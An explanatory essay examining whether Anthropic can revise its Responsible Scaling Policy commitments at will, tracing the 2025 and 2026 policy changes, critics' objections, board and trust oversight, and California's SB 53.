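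The text and the dates support Kelly's claim of last-minute weakening. Anthropic narrowed the insider requirement eight days before a launch that depended on it. The ASL-4 change is a less clear example because it came seven weeks before the launch and in the same update as a new threshold. Gallagher later wrote for The Midas Project that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. The insider change fits that description, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the old wording would have delayed Claude Opus 4.

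The complaint about language is the easiest to confirm, because the policy relies heavily on words such as "significantly", "substantially" and "sufficiently", which Anthropic does not define. Anthropic says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for CBRN-3, and it keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that worry it. There are good reasons not to publish such a list, but without it outsiders cannot tell exactly where the threshold is. Other parts of the policy are quite precise, including the fourfold rule for testing and an expectation that 5 to 10% of employees will work on security or related tasks. When the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what it means, and Anthropic aims to clarify it in the next update.

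## Do these changes show that Anthropic can revise its commitments at will?

Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without permission from anyone outside the company, and the person who led its latest rewrite has said so. Changes do need a vote of Anthropic's board, and the company has promised to publish every new version. The best evidence that it uses this freedom came in February 2026, after The Midas Project's criticism, when version 3.0 of the RSP dropped the commitment to pause development if safeguards fell short. California law now requires Anthropic to follow a published safety framework, but Anthropic meets that requirement with a document other than the RSP.

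### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises:

1. Anthropic writes its own voluntary commitments, and no law requires it to keep them.
2. It has removed or weakened several of them, once only eight days before releasing a model to which the commitment applied.
3. Nobody outside the company could have stopped it.

The conclusion is that Anthropic can revise its commitments at will, so outsiders should not rely on them.

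The first and third premises would establish that Anthropic has the power to change its commitments, even if it had never done so. The Midas Project's findings matter for the second premise, which is about whether Anthropic will use that power. The missing White House pledges add little, because the promise itself seems to have stayed in force. The two RSP changes of 2025 are better examples.

Few people seem to have used The Midas Project's work to argue that Anthropic can revise its commitments at will. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, made the argument bluntly on LessWrong in the second of two essays titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He said he would normally study a new policy's exact wording more closely, but Anthropic "can change the contents at any time". He still expected the policy to have some influence on the company's actions. *Anthropic's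 RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, discusses the loss of trust in Anthropic's commitments without mentioning The Midas Project.

The Midas Project's position is milder than the claim that Anthropic can revise its commitments at will. Gallagher predicts that companies under pressure tend to relax their commitments before a launch, which could be true even of a company with an elaborate amendment procedure.

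### What version 3.0 dropped

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, which include its existing ASL-3 protections. A separate list of recommendations for the whole industry includes security strong enough to stop theft by states, which the old policy would have required at its highest thresholds. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

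Anthropic has kept a conditional form of the pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, commits the company to delay a "highly capable" model as needed in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that helps to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation applies, and the first commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

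Version 3.0 replaced the old commitment with two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, give Anthropic's view of the overall danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic says it will strive not to make a goal easier simply because it cannot achieve it. Greenblatt suspected Anthropic of doing this when it narrowed its insider requirement in 2025. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early.

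Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its capability thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, politicians had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer, said Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but "that hasn't materialized as of yet."

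The timing is somewhat suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and, with it, the duty to show that the risks from misaligned models were acceptable.

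This looks similar to the insider change of May 2025, though less was immediately at stake. Anthropic had already met the other requirement at that threshold, ASL-3 security, and had published a report on Opus 4.6's capacity for sabotage anyway. The new Risk Reports cover similar topics. But Anthropic can now report that a risk is unacceptably high and still argue for deployment, which the old case for AI R&D-4 would not have allowed.

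### Was the pause commitment ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it could not later abandon.

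Karnofsky is right about Anthropic's power to revise its commitments, but he overstates how clearly it had warned people. As Williams and Freund point out, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Thirteen months later, in October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause in the policy's second version, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Until then, ordinary competition was not a stated reason for relaxing the rules.

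People who made decisions during that period have the strongest complaint. In the first of his two essays, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on and made future trust harder, both between labs and between labs and governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since given some indirect support to the point about reliance. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say how many had the pause commitment in mind, but a company that recruits on its good practices owes its recruits some stability in those practices.

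"Broken" may be too strong. Anthropic says it had not yet had to choose between pausing and letting less careful rivals set the pace, so it withdrew the commitment before failing to keep it. Mowshowitz credits the company for this because he considers an open break more honest than a silent one later, and "especially better than silently changing the RSP right before a release." He also says that almost nobody wants Anthropic to keep its old commitments purely because it made them.

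The stricter objection is that a promise its maker can change is not a commitment. This is roughly right in everyday morality, where only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. By that standard, the RSP was always closer to a published policy than to a promise. But a policy can still change what a company does while it is in force. Anthropic says it developed better filters for weapons-related content to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic is the only source for that motive, but the filters exist, and version 3.0 did not remove them.

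Williams and Freund came to a mixed verdict in a post on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which attributes such posts to their writers and not to the organisation. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because they thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on reflection. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they saw that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit it had reached a threshold. They preferred that Anthropic change the policy openly rather than keep a commitment it would later abandon through its escape clause.

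They also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. And they thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. The second criticism is strong because Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 does not explain the omission. A board vote takes little effort and is still useful if a rival doesn't hold one.

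In October 2026, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed the RSP rewrite among nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was to hold back its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, until stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. During those months, Anthropic also gave up its general commitment to delay models.

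On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In this case Anthropic held back without a binding rule, contrary to any prediction that it never would. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it wants, and critics had originally objected to that kind of flexibility.

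### Four meanings of "at will"

Anthropic responds to the charge that it changes its policy arbitrarily by saying that it follows a fixed procedure. Under the current RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the date it takes effect and records the differences in a changelog. Whether this is a good answer depends on what "at will" means.

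If "at will" means that no law prevents a change, the RSP's amendment procedure is irrelevant. The RSP is a voluntary policy and the procedure is part of it, so Anthropic could use it to change the procedure itself.

The Seoul commitments differ in that Anthropic does not control their text. They allow approaches to evolve, but no court or regulator will decide whether that lets a company change what it promised. If it doesn't, Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop when a model's risks exceed the company's thresholds.

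If "at will" means without anyone else's consent, Anthropic can revise its commitments at will, though Amodei personally needs the board's approval. The trust is the closest thing to an outside party in these decisions, because its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the board only has to consult it. The trust elects board members, which gives directors some reason to listen. Version 3.2, of April 2026, also gave the trust the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

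The trust has a veto in one case. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The veto does not extend to changes to the RSP. It also exists only because the RSP provides for it, and the board can amend the RSP after consulting the trust, so the board could remove the veto even if the trust objected.

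The strongest part of Anthropic's reply is that it gives public notice of changes. It keeps old versions of the RSP online, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Outsiders can also get wording corrected. After readers found unclear passages in version 3.0, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in version 3.1 and stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

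Still, the rule allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect, when nobody outside the company can influence the decision. The notices also vary in detail. Anthropic's updates page links to redlines for the small revisions from version 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. The changelog covers that rewrite in two sentences and refers readers to a blog post. Williams and Freund noticed that radiological, nuclear and cyber risks had disappeared from the policy and that the new text gave no reason.

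Anthropic cannot change its commitments "at will" in the last possible sense, which is without consequences. The company has lost trust among people who once defended it, and eight months after the rewrite its chief executive was still having to justify it. But Karnofsky expected people to be upset, and Anthropic went ahead anyway, so it must have found the consequences acceptable. They may have deterred other changes, but this is hard to judge because outsiders would rarely hear about a revision that Anthropic considered and abandoned.

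The three episodes differ a good deal on these points:

| | Website removal, March 2025 | RSP versions 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | RSP version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Unknown | The board, under the RSP's procedure | The board, under the RSP's procedure |
| Notice | None known; The Midas Project reported it | Changelog entries; the summary of 2.1 left out the dropped ASL-4 promise | Public announcement and blog post, but no linked redline |
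| Reasons given | Clark said the substance had not changed | Fixed levels added complexity; insider theft mattered less to the main threats | Unclear thresholds, hostile politics, and safeguards no company could achieve alone |
| What followed | Anthropic listed the pledges again by the end of August | Claude Opus 4 launched eight days after the second change; critics objected | Clarifications in 3.1, new powers for the trust in 3.2, and continuing criticism |

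Anthropic was most open about the change that weakened its commitments the most. In February 2026, it announced that it was separating its own plans from what it thought the industry should do, so a watchdog looking for unannounced edits would have had little to discover.

### What California law adds

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

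A company therefore now takes a legal risk if it ignores its published framework, but it can still legally weaken the framework as long as it explains the change, even afterward. Anthropic's own rule for the RSP sets a stricter deadline, requiring publication by the day a new version takes effect.

Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, rather than the RSP. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, without adopting any statutory definition, and leaves legal requirements to separate documents. So Anthropic can break or rewrite the RSP without automatically breaking the law or triggering the 30-day rule. But SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it might violate the law.

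According to Mowshowitz, Calvin objected to this separation, calling the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. SB 53 requires a framework to address the risks of internal use, but it lets the company decide how firmly to commit itself. Amodei defended both the separate framework and the RSP rewrite on the grounds of flexibility. There is a good case for keeping some promises out of a legally enforceable document, because a company that faces penalties for missing an ambitious goal will probably set a modest one. But this leaves Anthropic's more ambitious promises with the least legal protection.

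The legal limits could change. In October 2026, critics attacked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, partly because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal rules that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The rules would also limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He described Anthropic's first steps in this direction as voluntary measures that it hopes "to formalize over time".
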